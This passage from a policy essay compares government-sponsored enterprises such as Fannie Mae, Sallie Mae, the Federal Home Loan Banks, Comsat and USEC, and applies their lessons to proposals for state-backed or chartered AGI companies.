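The missing details mattered a great deal to investors because the Treasury had not decided what to do with its senior preferred claim, which the Real Estate Roundtable put at $400 billion in early 2026. The Treasury also holds warrants for 79.9 per cent of the common stock, which expire in September 2028. In June 2026 Trump said the companies were worth $1 trillion, while the investment bank KBW kept to its estimate of $200 billion to $250 billion. The table below shows what the other common shareholders would have left, ignoring older preferred stock and any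 newly issued shares.

| Value of the two companies | If the Treasury keeps its $400 billion claim | If it cancels the claim |
|---|---|---|
| $225 billion | Nothing | $45 billion |
| $500 billion | $20 billion | $101 billion |

Cancelling the claim would therefore transfer between $45 billion and about $80 billion from taxpayers to private investors. Keeping it would make the companies very hard to sell, since few people would buy shares that rank behind a claim worth more than the company.

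The investor Bill Ackman wants the Treasury to treat the companies' payments of about $300 billion as full repayment of the $191 billion it advanced. His arithmetic is reasonable, since the companies would have cleared the debt in 2017 if every payment above the original 10 per cent dividend had reduced it. But it includes no fee for the government's backing of trillions of dollars of mortgages since 2008.

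The plans lost momentum during 2026. HousingWire attributes this partly to the administration's attention shifting to the Middle East conflict and the cost of housing. In June Trump said a sale was still possible but would not be rushed (Wolak 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). From 30 June Pulte also served as acting director of national intelligence, and analysts doubted he would have enough time for a complicated restructuring. Treasury Secretary Bessent then postponed the ownership question to 2027 or 2028.

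By mid-November the companies' shares had fallen more than 60 per cent from the previous year's highs, and mortgage rates had passed 7 per cent. Kaufman reports that the bank Mizuho had cut about 12 percentage points from its estimated odds of a release by 2028. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, want any release to come with congressional oversight and safeguards for affordable housing. They can make a release slower and more embarrassing, though they cannot easily force one.

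### Two companies that a President can direct

The best argument for continued government control is that it ended many of the practices described in earlier sections. Managers cannot lobby for lower capital requirements or expand a portfolio to meet an earnings target. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group that opposes releasing the companies, adds that they have no duty to maximise profits for shareholders. Releasing them could restore that duty, and with it the incentive to spend money in Washington.

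But the same control lets a President direct two companies that guarantee about half of American mortgage debt. On 8 January 2026, according to GOBankingRates' *Trump 2026*, Trump announced that they would buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to lower housing costs. Each company held just under $100 billion in its portfolio and was allowed $225 billion under its contract with the Treasury, so together they had room for about $250 billion more. The President could therefore order the purchases without asking Congress.

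The purchases might lower mortgage rates a little, but they would also bring back the business that Greenspan had tried to shrink, and taxpayers would bear most of the interest-rate risk. In 2005 the Senate Banking Committee had at least debated the size of the portfolios in public before voting on them.

Pulte's position removed another check. As director of FHFA he was responsible for supervising the companies, and as chairman of both boards he helped run them, so he was in effect supervising himself. As conservator, FHFA already combined these jobs, but the chairmanships gave both to one man. In 2025 Pulte also referred several of Trump's political opponents, and the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, to the Justice Department over alleged mortgage fraud, which they denied. A housing regulator may properly report fraud, but choosing prominent opponents of the President makes the referrals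 look political.

In October 2026 Ackman called a release from conservatorship "politically critical", arguing that a future Democratic administration could use the companies against the Republican Party. McAlinden (2026), in *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*, quotes him as saying that the Biden administration had granted mortgages on favourable terms because of skin colour. McAlinden notes that the 2023 fee changes depended on credit scores and down payments, and were not centred on race.

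Ackman has invested heavily in the companies and would profit from the release he recommends. His general point still holds for both parties, because whoever wins an election gains control over which mortgages the companies buy and what they charge. Full private ownership would remove some of that power, but the history up to 2008 shows what can replace it. A limited share sale looks like the worst choice, because the President would keep control and the companies would again have private investors hoping for favours.

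A narrower remedy is to limit what a conservator may do. A law could let the conservator reduce risk freely but require a vote in Congress before it buys assets to influence the economy. The law could also forbid the regulator to sit on the company's board. These limits would slow an emergency response, so they should take effect only after the first year or two of conservatorship.

### How Sallie Mae left

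Sallie Mae, formally the Student Loan Marketing Association, gave up its government-sponsored status without having failed. Congress created it in 1972 to buy student loans from banks, much as Fannie Mae buys mortgages. By the mid-1990s the status was worth less to its owners because Sallie Mae faced a new fee and competition from the federal loan programme of 1993, and its charter kept it out of other businesses. Its shares were trading at liquidation value at the time, according to American Banker's *Sallie Mae Points Way for GSEs' Overhaul*.

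Stricter supervision was also likely. GAO had recommended a single regulator for all GSEs, with capital requirements and powers similar to those for banks, according to LittleSis' *Sallie Mae and Government Accountability Office*. Sallie Mae opposed this, saying it did not want to manage its business "for the regulators". FedFin, a consultancy, concludes that the user fee prompted the privatisation.

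In September 1996 Congress passed a law for Sallie Mae's exit, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Reorganization of Student Loan Marketing Association through formation of Holding Company*. It allowed Sallie Mae's shareholders to exchange their shares for shares in a new, ordinary holding company, which took over the staff and most of the property. The old GSE became a subsidiary of that company, kept its privileges for a limited period, and had to close by 30 September 2008.

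| Condition | What it prevented |
|---|---|
| The old GSE could buy loans until September 2007, and could not normally issue debt maturing after September 2008 | An abrupt end to student lending, or a permanent transition |
| It kept separate money, books and offices, and could not lend to the holding company or guarantee its debts | The new business borrowing directly on the GSE's credit |
| The holding company had to top up the GSE's capital if it fell below the legal standard | Owners taking the good assets and leaving the government with the risk |
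| At closure, a trust had to hold enough cash or federal securities to pay every remaining bond | Losses or uncertainty for old creditors |
| The new company could not use the Sallie Mae name on its debt, and had to state that the government did not guarantee it | Investors assuming that the old guarantee had moved |
| Regulators could extend the GSE's lending role if students could not get loans | A shortage caused by the exit itself |

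Sallie Mae's exit was formally voluntary, but American Banker's *Dissidents Are Elected to Lead Sallie As Private Direct-to-Student* explains that the government would liquidate the company by 2013 if shareholders did not approve a plan by March 1998. In May 1997 the board and a group of dissident shareholders proposed rival plans, and neither won enough votes. Later that year the dissidents won control by 25.5 million shares to 18.5 million. The conversion itself passed overwhelmingly, so shareholders had disagreed much more about who should run the private company than about whether to create one.

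The company then refinanced more than $100 billion of the GSE's assets, according to the Reason Foundation's *Sallie Mae Concludes Privatization*. Only $1.85 billion of the old bonds remained for the trust. On 29 December 2004, Treasury officials signed the documents that dissolved the GSE, almost four years before the deadline.

The government charged very little for this. The new company paid $5 million for the Sallie Mae name and gave the District of Columbia warrants for one per cent of its shares. The warrants let the District buy the shares at their average price from just before the law passed, so they had value only if the shares rose.

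Competitors thought Sallie Mae had got a bargain. One banker complained in 1997 that it had built its infrastructure "on the backs of the taxpayer" and would now use it to lend directly to students. FedFin, which had clients among these competitors, says they had to retreat because Sallie Mae escaped its old restrictions while it still had cheap funding. Stanton (2008), in *Reducing government involvement in a market*, agrees that Sallie Mae's years as a GSE gave it the scale and low costs that later made it dominant. The separation rules protected the GSE's money from the holding company's debts, but they could not remove the advantage the company already had.

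### Why it was easier

Sallie Mae was much smaller than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with $48 billion of assets in 1997. Fannie Mae alone owned or guaranteed almost $1.4 trillion of assets and securities in 2000. Sallie Mae was also solvent, and its owners wanted to leave the arrangement. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Is Sallie Mae a Model for GSE Privatization?* reports that analysts considered Sallie Mae younger, less dominant and less controversial than the housing companies.

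The most important difference was that the government guaranteed most of the student loans Sallie Mae bought, and continued to do so after the company became private. Students could therefore still borrow on similar terms even though Sallie Mae had lost its implicit guarantee. Most mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy have no federal insurance, so investors rely on the companies' guarantee and the Treasury's support for it. For the two companies to exit in the same way, the government would need to guarantee the mortgage-backed securities separately and charge a fee. That would probably protect borrowers from higher mortgage rates, but it would leave taxpayers with much of the risk.

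A new charter can copy Sallie Mae's exit procedure while the company is still small. It should set a closing date, a transition of several years and a default outcome that the owners like less than leaving. Unlike the 1996 law, it should ban new activities until the company has given up its cheap funding. It should also charge a realistic price for the customers, systems and reputation that public support helped to build. If the public still needs a guarantee after the company leaves, the legislature should attach it to the loans or services, so that any qualified firm can use it.

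## Comparing other ways to combine private ownership with a public purpose

Before 2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had outside shareholders, an unpriced guarantee, thin capital and no price controls all at once, so we cannot tell from their history alone which of their troubles any hybrid charter would produce. Other organisations have mixed private ownership with a public purpose on different terms.

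### Member ownership at the Federal Home Loan Banks

The eleven Federal Home Loan Banks are government-sponsored enterprises owned entirely by the institutions they lend to, about 6,500 banks, credit unions, insurers and others. They sell bonds to fund these loans, which are called advances. Investors expect the government to repay the bonds if the Home Loan Banks can't, as they did with Fannie Mae's.

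In 2024 CBO estimated that this belief cuts the banks' borrowing costs by 0.4 percentage points. On $800 billion of new debt that year, the savings over the life of the debt were worth $6.3 billion. Tax and regulatory exemptions brought the total subsidy to about $7.3 billion, though CBO thought it could be anywhere from $5.7 billion to $8.9 billion. In return, the banks must spend 10 per cent of their net income on affordable housing, which came to $350 million, or about 5 per cent of the subsidy.

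Member ownership changes who can keep the rest of the subsidy. A Home Loan Bank has little reason to overcharge its members for advances, because the extra profit would belong to them. CBO thinks almost all of the remaining subsidy reaches members through cheap advances or dividends.

But the members are financial firms, not home buyers, and they can spend an advance on any kind of loan or investment without disclosing how they use it. CBO therefore declined to estimate how much the system lowers mortgage rates. Lenders that cannot join made more than 57 per cent of new mortgages in 2022. Member ownership seems to have stopped the enterprise from keeping the subsidy, but not to have ensured that the public gets it.

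The Home Loan Banks also came through the 2008 crisis without Treasury capital. They have never lost money on an advance, because they demand collateral worth more than the loan. A member that pledges $100 of single-family mortgages can borrow about $72 on average. Each bank is also liable for the debts of all the others.

The Home Loan Banks were in a safer business than Fannie Mae, lending against mortgages rather than guaranteeing them, so member ownership may not explain this record. When they did take credit risk, by buying private mortgage bonds, several lost money. The Seattle bank never recovered and merged with the Des Moines bank in 2015. The Farm Credit System, which is also owned by its borrowers, needed the rescue of 1987.

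### Advances to the banks that failed in 2023

The collateral that protects a Home Loan Bank can shift losses to others. Silicon Valley Bank was the San Francisco Home Loan Bank's largest borrower at the end of 2022, with $15 billion of advances. Signature Bank's advances rose from $2.6 billion to $11.3 billion during 2022. First Republic's long-term advances doubled to $28.1 billion in the first three months of 2023. All three had failed by 1 May, and the Home Loan Banks lost nothing.

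Suppose a hypothetical bank owes $70 billion to insured depositors and $20 billion to uninsured ones, and its assets are worth $85 billion. If it closes today, the two groups share the $5 billion shortfall in proportion to what they are owed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers the insured depositors' share, about $3.9 billion.

Now suppose the bank first borrows $20 billion from a Home Loan Bank and pays off the uninsured depositors. When it fails, the Home Loan Bank collects its $20 billion first. That leaves $65 billion for the insured depositors, and the FDIC loses the full $5 billion. The FDIC loses more if the loan keeps the bank open long enough to incur further losses.

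The first of these effects mattered less in March 2023, because regulators chose to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. The delay is the more serious worry, because a lender that cannot lose money has little reason to check whether its borrower is sound.

GAO's *Federal Home Loan Banks* (2025) is more reassuring. It found that from 2015 to 2024, banks that borrowed more from the system were less likely to fail, after allowing for their financial health and the state of the economy. That result came mostly from small banks, while large banks accounted for 97 per cent of the increase in borrowing in early 2023. This is good evidence that advances help small banks, but it does not settle the argument about large banks in trouble.

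### Has the hybrid form failed again?

Layton (2024) argues in *The GSE Public-Private Hybrid Model Flunks Again* that every government-sponsored enterprise drifts from its mission towards profit for its owners and executives. Congress set up the Home Loan Banks in 1932 for mortgage lenders that could not borrow from the Federal Reserve. In 1989 it admitted commercial banks, even though they could borrow from the Federal Reserve. A former Home Loan Bank executive told Layton that the system's managers had lobbied for this change because their old customers, the thrifts, were collapsing.

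Since 1999 members of the Home Loan Banks have also been able to pledge the mortgage securities that many banks hold as a cash reserve, so a bank with no mortgage business can borrow. At least one Home Loan Bank advertised its advances as cheaper than deposits. Most of the eleven chief executives earn $2 million or more, while the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York earns $430,000. When FHFA began to review the system in 2022, the banks increased their lobbying spending by 40 per cent.

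The banks may still be investing for profit, although Layton believes that FHFA's limits have stopped them. Their investments reached a record $484 billion in 2025, and the Chicago and San Francisco banks held as much in investments as in advances, according to the Coalition for Federal Home Loan Bank Reform's *Federal Home Loan Bank (FHLBank) System, 2025 Combined Financial Report* (2026). Some of this money is a necessary reserve, and the coalition is campaigning for change, but the banks still seem to be drifting from their public purpose.

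The banks reject the charge. Donovan (2024), the head of their joint council, argues in *Critics have misread the CBO's report on the Federal Home Loan banks* that investors pay for the subsidy by accepting lower returns and that taxpayers pay nothing. Donovan attributes the bonds' safety to the collateral and the shared liability, and notes that each bond states that it has no federal guarantee.

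Investors are not making a donation when they accept a lower return, because they expect the government to bear some of the risk. CBO compared the banks with private institutions of similar risk, which allowed for the added safety that collateral gives the bonds. Donovan also points out that the banks have volunteered to raise their housing contributions to 15 per cent of net income. On CBO's figures that would be about $525 million, still only 7 per cent of the subsidy.

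The council also commissioned an Urban Institute study, summarised in *FHLBank benefits at least 1.9 times guarantee costs* (Sinnock, 2025). The study estimates the system's benefits at $13.2 billion a year or more. About $10.5 billion of this comes from reducing the damage of major crises, so the total depends heavily on how often such crises happen and how many the banks prevent. The study separately estimates that homeowners save $3.8 billion through cheaper mortgages. In 2024, Donovan cited research that put this saving at $13 billion a year.

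Another Urban Institute study linked advances to large increases in property lending. *Revising Myths about the Federal Home Loan Banks* (Cornelissen, Chutani and Weiland 2026) objects that GAO had examined the same relationship a month earlier and found a much smaller effect.

Layton proposes a board of government employees with power over the enterprises' pay, budgets and housing plans. The model is the Federal Reserve Board, which oversees regional Reserve Banks that are also privately owned, by their member banks. But federal law caps the Reserve Banks' dividends and sends most of their other profits to the Treasury, and that cap may have done as much as the Board to keep them on their mission. Layton also wants the new board to be politically independent, which is much harder to arrange after Trump v. Slaughter.

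Congress is divided over what to do about the Federal Home Loan Banks. Williams (2026), in *Republicans tout Federal Home Loan Banks' liquidity role*, reports on House Republican drafts that would strengthen the banks as emergency lenders. Hurley (2026), in *The Home Loan banks may be facing stormy weather in 2027*, wrote in August that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee were seriously sceptical of the banks, which could mean trouble for the banks if Democrats won the House in November, as they then did.

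### Comsat

In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a profit-making company that was to help build a global satellite network. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, calls the law a compromise. Congress would not give satellites to the telephone and telegraph companies alone, but it rejected government ownership too.

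The law reserved half the shares for those companies, known as carriers, and barred any other shareholder from owning more than 10 per cent. The carriers elected six directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates.

Comsat's main privilege was its position as the American participant in the global system. NASA would launch Comsat's satellites, but Comsat had to pay for the launches, and the law did not guarantee Comsat's debts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to make sure that customers shared in any savings from the new technology. After the first share issue, Comsat needed the FCC's approval to borrow or to sell more stock.

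The ownership rules created a conflict at home, because carriers such as AT&T were Comsat's customers and also owned undersea cables that competed with it. Comsat also had a conflict with its foreign partners in Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 and that owned the satellites jointly. Comsat held the American share, at first more than half, and managed the network. Its partners did not want an American company to run a system they partly owned, and agreements that took effect in 1973 provided for Intelsat to have its own management.

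Lockheed Martin bought Comsat in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company the following year. Some recent plans for AI companies are modeled on Intelsat. Comsat never needed a federal rescue, which is encouraging, but it worked in a growing industry and never faced anything like the housing crash. Its record provides very little evidence about whether the three directors appointed by the President made a difference.

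### The United States Enrichment Corporation

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over twenty years. Russia would dilute it into fuel for power stations. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government corporation that enriched uranium, acted as the American buyer. In July 1998 the government sold USEC to private shareholders for about $1.9 billion and left it in charge of the purchases.

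USEC had valuable privileges. It leased the government's two enrichment plants, controlled the Russian fuel entering the American market, and received nearly 73 million pounds of natural uranium from the Energy Department. It also had a reason to dislike the Russian deal, because each delivery reduced the work at its own plants.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reports that when prices fell, USEC made less profit than it had expected on the fuel it bought from Russia. It paid Russia a fixed price, adjusted for inflation, and still resold the fuel at a profit under older contracts. In 1999 USEC considered resigning as the government's buyer unless it received $200 million. The Energy Secretary replied that its true need might be "much lower, or zero". USEC got no money and stayed, after deciding that leaving would cost it more.

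The government was in a weak position during this dispute because officials had not prepared the procedure for replacing USEC that a 1998 executive order required.

The protection for the plants also failed. The sale terms barred USEC from closing either plant before 2005 unless certain events occurred, such as its credit rating falling below investment grade. That happened in February 2000, and by June USEC had announced that it would close the plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The Energy Department then said it would spend $630 million, about a third of what the government had earned from the sale, partly to keep the plant on standby.

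Russia delivered the full 500 tons by 2013, although the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* had warned that shipments might end permanently unless the government took the job back. Deliveries stopped five times in the early years, but three of those delays happened because Russia could not sell the natural uranium it received in part exchange. Congress's import limits were partly to blame. Officials told GAO that USEC had paid on time and done its job satisfactorily.

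According to a follow-up to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the government refused in 2002 to let USEC also import newly made Russian uranium, because it thought a private company should not use its public role to get deals that its rivals could not.

USEC filed for bankruptcy in 2014 and emerged as Centrus Energy. It had received federal help until shortly before then. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group, cites a GAO finding that the Energy Department broke legal restrictions in four uranium transfers in 2012 and 2013 that benefited the company.

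### Explicit guarantees and regulated returns

Ginnie Mae reverses Fannie Mae's arrangement. The government owns the guarantor, and private lenders issue the securities, using loans that the FHA, the VA or the Agriculture Department already backs. If a family stops paying, the lender keeps paying investors and files a claim with the agency that backed the loan. If the lender fails, Ginnie Mae pays the investors. The government can therefore let any one lender fail without harming the people who hold its securities. Taxpayers still bear most of the risk on the loans, so the arrangement's soundness depends on the agencies' lending standards and fees.

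In its 2010 study of what might replace Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, CBO compared three models:

- Private firms issue mortgage securities, and the government guarantees them for a fee. Private capital takes the first losses, but the government may set the fee too low.
- A federal agency guarantees the mortgages itself. Lending is steadier in a crisis and more of the subsidy reaches borrowers, but taxpayers take most of the credit risk.
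- Private firms do everything without a guarantee. They have the strongest reason to be careful, unless investors decide that the government would rescue them anyway.

The first model does not specify how many firms should take part. If any qualified firm can issue guaranteed securities, competition should pass more of the guarantee's benefit to borrowers. A few licensed utilities would be easier to supervise and could be required to serve every lender. But each would be so large that the government would have to rescue it if it failed, would depend entirely on housing, and might come to dominate its regulator.

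Some proposals, including Paulson's in 2009, would also regulate the utility's returns. For every $100 of mortgages it guarantees, the utility could charge:

fee = expected losses + running costs + (allowed return × capital)

As an illustration, expected losses of $0.05, costs of $0.07 and an allowed pre-tax return of 10 per cent on $4 of capital give a fee of $0.52. If the utility held $5 of capital instead, the fee would rise to $0.62, adding $300 a year to the cost of a $300,000 loan. The utility would earn more by holding more capital, whereas Fannie Mae raised its returns by holding less.

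A limit on returns also discourages gambling. The company in the earlier example had $1 billion of shareholders' money and could make a bet that would gain $3 billion or lose $4 billion. If a commission limited its profit to 10 per cent of capital, shareholders would gain $100 million or lose their $1 billion, so they would refuse the bet even if creditors expected a rescue. The limit has this effect only if the commission does not let the company raise fees later to recover its losses. The commission also needs honest accounts to enforce the limit. A utility that must pass its savings on to customers has less reason to cut costs.

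### The forms side by side

| Form | Owners | Federal guarantee | Limits on profit | Who chooses directors | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008 | Outside shareholders | Implicit | None | Shareholders 13, President 5 at each company | Federal control since 2008 |
| Federal Home Loan Banks | Member institutions | Implicit | None, but 10 per cent of net income goes to housing | Members | Still operating |
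| Comsat | Carriers and other investors | None on its debt | FCC control of rates | Carriers 6, other shareholders 6, President 3 | Lockheed Martin bought it in 2000 |
| USEC after 1998 | Outside shareholders | None on its debt | None | Shareholders | Bankruptcy in 2014 |
| Ginnie Mae and its issuers | Government owns the guarantor, private investors own most issuers | Explicit, on the securities | Competition between issuers | President appoints Ginnie Mae's head, issuers choose their own boards | Still operating |
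| Proposed mortgage utility | Private shareholders | Explicit, on the securities | Commission sets a target return | Depends on the law | Congress has not created one |

USEC is the most useful comparison for separating the hazards of a hybrid charter. Its creditors did not assume the government would rescue it, and its debt lost its investment-grade rating within two years of privatization. USEC still put its shareholders ahead of a nuclear security agreement when the two conflicted. The conflict between profit and mission can therefore arise without a government guarantee, and probably comes with private ownership of a public task. Fannie Mae's enormous borrowing on thin capital looks more like a product of its particular terms, since it required both creditors who expected a rescue and a law that allowed it to hold so little capital.

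Five arrangements cannot prove much more than that. They differ in industry, size, period and charter, so each outcome has several possible explanations. Comsat, for example, had no guarantee but also had regulated rates, and nobody can say which mattered more. Hybrids that ended in scandal also attract more study than quiet ones, so the form may look worse than it is. Someone drafting a charter can learn more from the documented steps by which each arrangement went wrong than from the count of successes and failures. USEC could threaten to resign because the government had no other buyer ready, and a charter can require that one be ready.

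## Judging proposals for state-backed and publicly chartered AI companies

Several writers and politicians want to tie the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies more closely to the state. Some of their plans would create a chartered AI consortium, meaning an AI developer that has at least some private owners and either a special public charter or official backing. Others would only make the government a shareholder in ordinary companies.

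Most of the consortium plans concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work people do. They are based on the expectation that AGI will bring enormous profits and serious dangers, including systems that nobody can control and governments or companies that use AI to seize power.

### What each proposal would create

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. In one version of the plan, several companies compete under regulation, much as they do now. In the other, governments help a single "AGI Corp" gain a large lead over its competitors. Bostrom does not choose between them. Only the single-company version looks much like Fannie Mae, because it gives one private company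 official favours that its rivals lack.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium that Comsat once managed. Nine countries would found the project by treaty, and it would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the AI. Private investors could buy shares but would have no vote, so the project would be a hybrid more in its funding and workforce than in its control.

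In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme. In that programme, allies share the costs and Lockheed Martin leads the work. Under the proposal, the American government would make the main decisions and the companies would earn a profit. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

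The plans for public shareholdings need no special charter. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The administration was reportedly already talking to OpenAI (Chen, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, 2026). In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to a public fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*, 2026).

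A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, would go much further by imposing a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million (Roll Call, 2026).

| Proposal | Private owners | Special public status | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, one company | Yes, with votes | Official backing, perhaps the only licence | A working paper |
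| Bostrom, several companies | Yes, with votes | Only pledges to respect investors' property | Close to the existing industry |
| Intelsat for AGI | Yes, without votes | A treaty | A research note, which MacAskill does not plan to develop further |
| Allied partnership | Companies as partners | An agreement between governments | A research paper |
| OpenAI's 5 per cent idea | Yes | None | No public agreement |
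| Sanders's 50 per cent tax | Yes | None | Not passed, and lapses in January 2027 unless he reintroduces it |
| Trump's talks with OpenAI | Yes | None | No public agreement |

Trump has publicly raised the idea of a government stake in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, but he had not approached the company by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). Charles's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned against the idea.

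### Two plans against the same tests

The questions from Fannie Mae's history apply most directly to Bostrom's proposal for a single company and to the Intelsat plan.

| Test | Bostrom's single company | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Subsidies, tax breaks, rules that hold back rivals, and a government that could "waive antitrust enforcement" | Members ban the largest training runs outside the project |
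| Guarantee | None, though official status might bring "a low cost of capital" | None, though member governments put up most of the money |
| Limits | No cap on size or debt | No cap on size or debt |
| Mission | A public benefit charter is optional | Safe, secure and beneficial AGI, with a definition of each word |
| Supervision | The host government | A board of member governments |
| Political influence | Recommends lobbying, to protect investors | No rule on lobbying by the contractors |
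| Failure | No procedure for insolvency | No procedure for insolvency |
| Exit | No closing date | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner |

Neither proposal was meant as a finished charter. MacAskill expects to be wrong about the details and gives them so that others can criticise them. The blanks in the table are still worth noticing, because the 1992 law also contained almost no provisions for handling failure, and the government needed such provisions in 2008.

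### Cheap capital without a guarantee

Bostrom expects AGI Corp's "special status and official sanction" to help it raise money cheaply, and suggests it could use the money to buy its competitors. The plan includes no government guarantee of the company's debts, but neither did Fannie Mae's charter. Once AGI Corp had bought its rivals and the armed forces depended on it, lenders would have good reason to expect a rescue.

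Suppose the company owes $300 billion, an invented figure, and expected support cuts its interest rate by 0.40 percentage points, roughly the advantage that economists measured for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac:

0.40% × $300 billion = $1.2 billion a year

That is less than a quarter of what Layton thinks the two housing companies gained from cheap debt in 2005. But the 0.40-point figure is based on companies that would have had good credit ratings without a guarantee, and a guarantee is worth more to a risky borrower. If lenders would otherwise charge AGI Corp 3 percentage points more, the guarantee would save it $9 billion a year on the same debt.

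Part of AGI Corp's cheap capital would come from its lack of competitors rather than from taxpayers. Its profits would be safer, so lenders would charge it less even if they were certain that the government would not rescue it. Estimating the subsidy would require separating this effect from that of an expected rescue, which would be hard with no similar company for comparison.

No AI company has such a guarantee. But in November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the chips the company needed. She explained that a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against the same equity, which are the two advantages Fannie Mae had.

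Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her use of the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". The next day Altman wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which other companies would own.

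David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, also ruled out a bailout. He pointed out that the country had at least five major developers of advanced AI, so others would take the place of one that failed. Those competitors are a much better reason to believe him than the announcement itself, because the government can let a company fail if others can replace it. The single-company plan would remove them, which is a reason to be wary of it.

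The cost of the Intelsat plan would be more visible from the start, because Congress would have to vote for the money. Member governments would buy shares, and the United States would pay for 52 per cent of the equity. Forethought expects the largest training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, which would make the American share $520 billion. Congress might reject the plan because of that cost.

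A project short of cash might borrow instead, and lenders would expect the governments that owned it to repay the debt if it could not. The plan does not list borrowing among the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, so the United States could probably approve it alone. Adding borrowing to that list would be a simple improvement.

### Protecting investors from the government

AGI Corp's investors would have more to fear from the government than from bankruptcy, because politicians would be tempted to seize the company or tax away its profits if it became extremely profitable. Bostrom therefore wants to make expropriation as difficult and costly as the law allows, and political leaders to keep "pledging no confiscatory taxes or nationalization". Foreign governments that trust the pledge might invest in the company instead of racing against it or sabotaging it.

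The worry is well founded, because Fannie Mae's shareholders lost nearly all the company's profits after 2012 and the courts gave them very little back. But the pledges would take away tools that a government may need. One is a special fee, like the one Congress put on Sallie Mae, which was part of the reason Sallie Mae gave up its government-sponsored status. Another is the power to take over a failing company. A regulator has to do this over a weekend, and a broad promise of non-interference could prevent it.

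The pledges look even worse if a rescue is expected, because shareholders would have an official promise that they could keep the gains while creditors would have an unofficial one that the public would cover the losses. A narrower pledge would let the government take over an insolvent or dangerous company immediately and have a court settle compensation afterwards.

Bostrom also suggests physical protection. AGI Corp could keep data centres and copies of its models abroad. A group of foreign countries could hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would stop running unless enough of those countries kept sending a signal. This would make an American seizure much less attractive. The keys would also let foreign governments interrupt a lawful rescue, so all the holders would need to agree on an exception in advance.

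The plan comes closest to repeating Fannie Mae's history in its advice on politics. Bostrom lists lobbying among the protections for investors, and wants members of the political and economic elite to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation. Fannie Mae built a similar coalition of builders, bankers and housing groups. They defended it against nationalisation, which nobody was seriously proposing, and against higher capital requirements. Legislators who own shares in AGI Corp would have the same reason to resist an expensive safety rule as to resist confiscation.

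Bostrom replies that the host government would keep its power to block unsafe products and even to stop developers from building more advanced models. He adds that the company could have a stronger board than usual and a charter that lets directors put the public good ahead of profit. He also suggests that if AI advanced too fast for ordinary rule-making, officials could work inside the company or sit on an oversight board.

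These safeguards are worth having, but they resemble ones that disappointed at Fannie Mae. OFHEO had the legal power to forbid excessive pay but hardly used it, and the five directors appointed by the President changed little. The plan lacks protection for the regulator, such as a budget that the company's allies in Congress cannot cut. The plan would also be safer if pension funds and broad public funds held the shares and officials with power over the company held none, though this would give up part of the protection that Bostrom wants from elite ownership.

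Bostrom replies more convincingly when he compares the plan with its alternatives. A project run by the American government would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere, and would give one executive branch control of a technology useful for surveillance and coups. A private company and a government that can each block the other may be less dangerous. Bostrom calculates that even if every American had an equal share in a national project, its benefits would be spread less equally across the world than share ownership is now. The Gini coefficient, which is 1 when one person owns everything, would be about 0.96 for the national project and is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

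That is a fair argument against nationalisation. It supports the version with several companies at least as well as the single company, however, and that version needs neither the waived antitrust law nor the rules against rivals. The industry may be drifting towards it anyway. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

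### A project that licenses its own rivals

The main argument for a single developer is safety. A developer with a long lead can stop for six months to test a worrying model, but when several companies are close together, any that stops will fall behind. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable at the right moment, so he wants the Intelsat project to have at least a temporary monopoly. He would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over its development.

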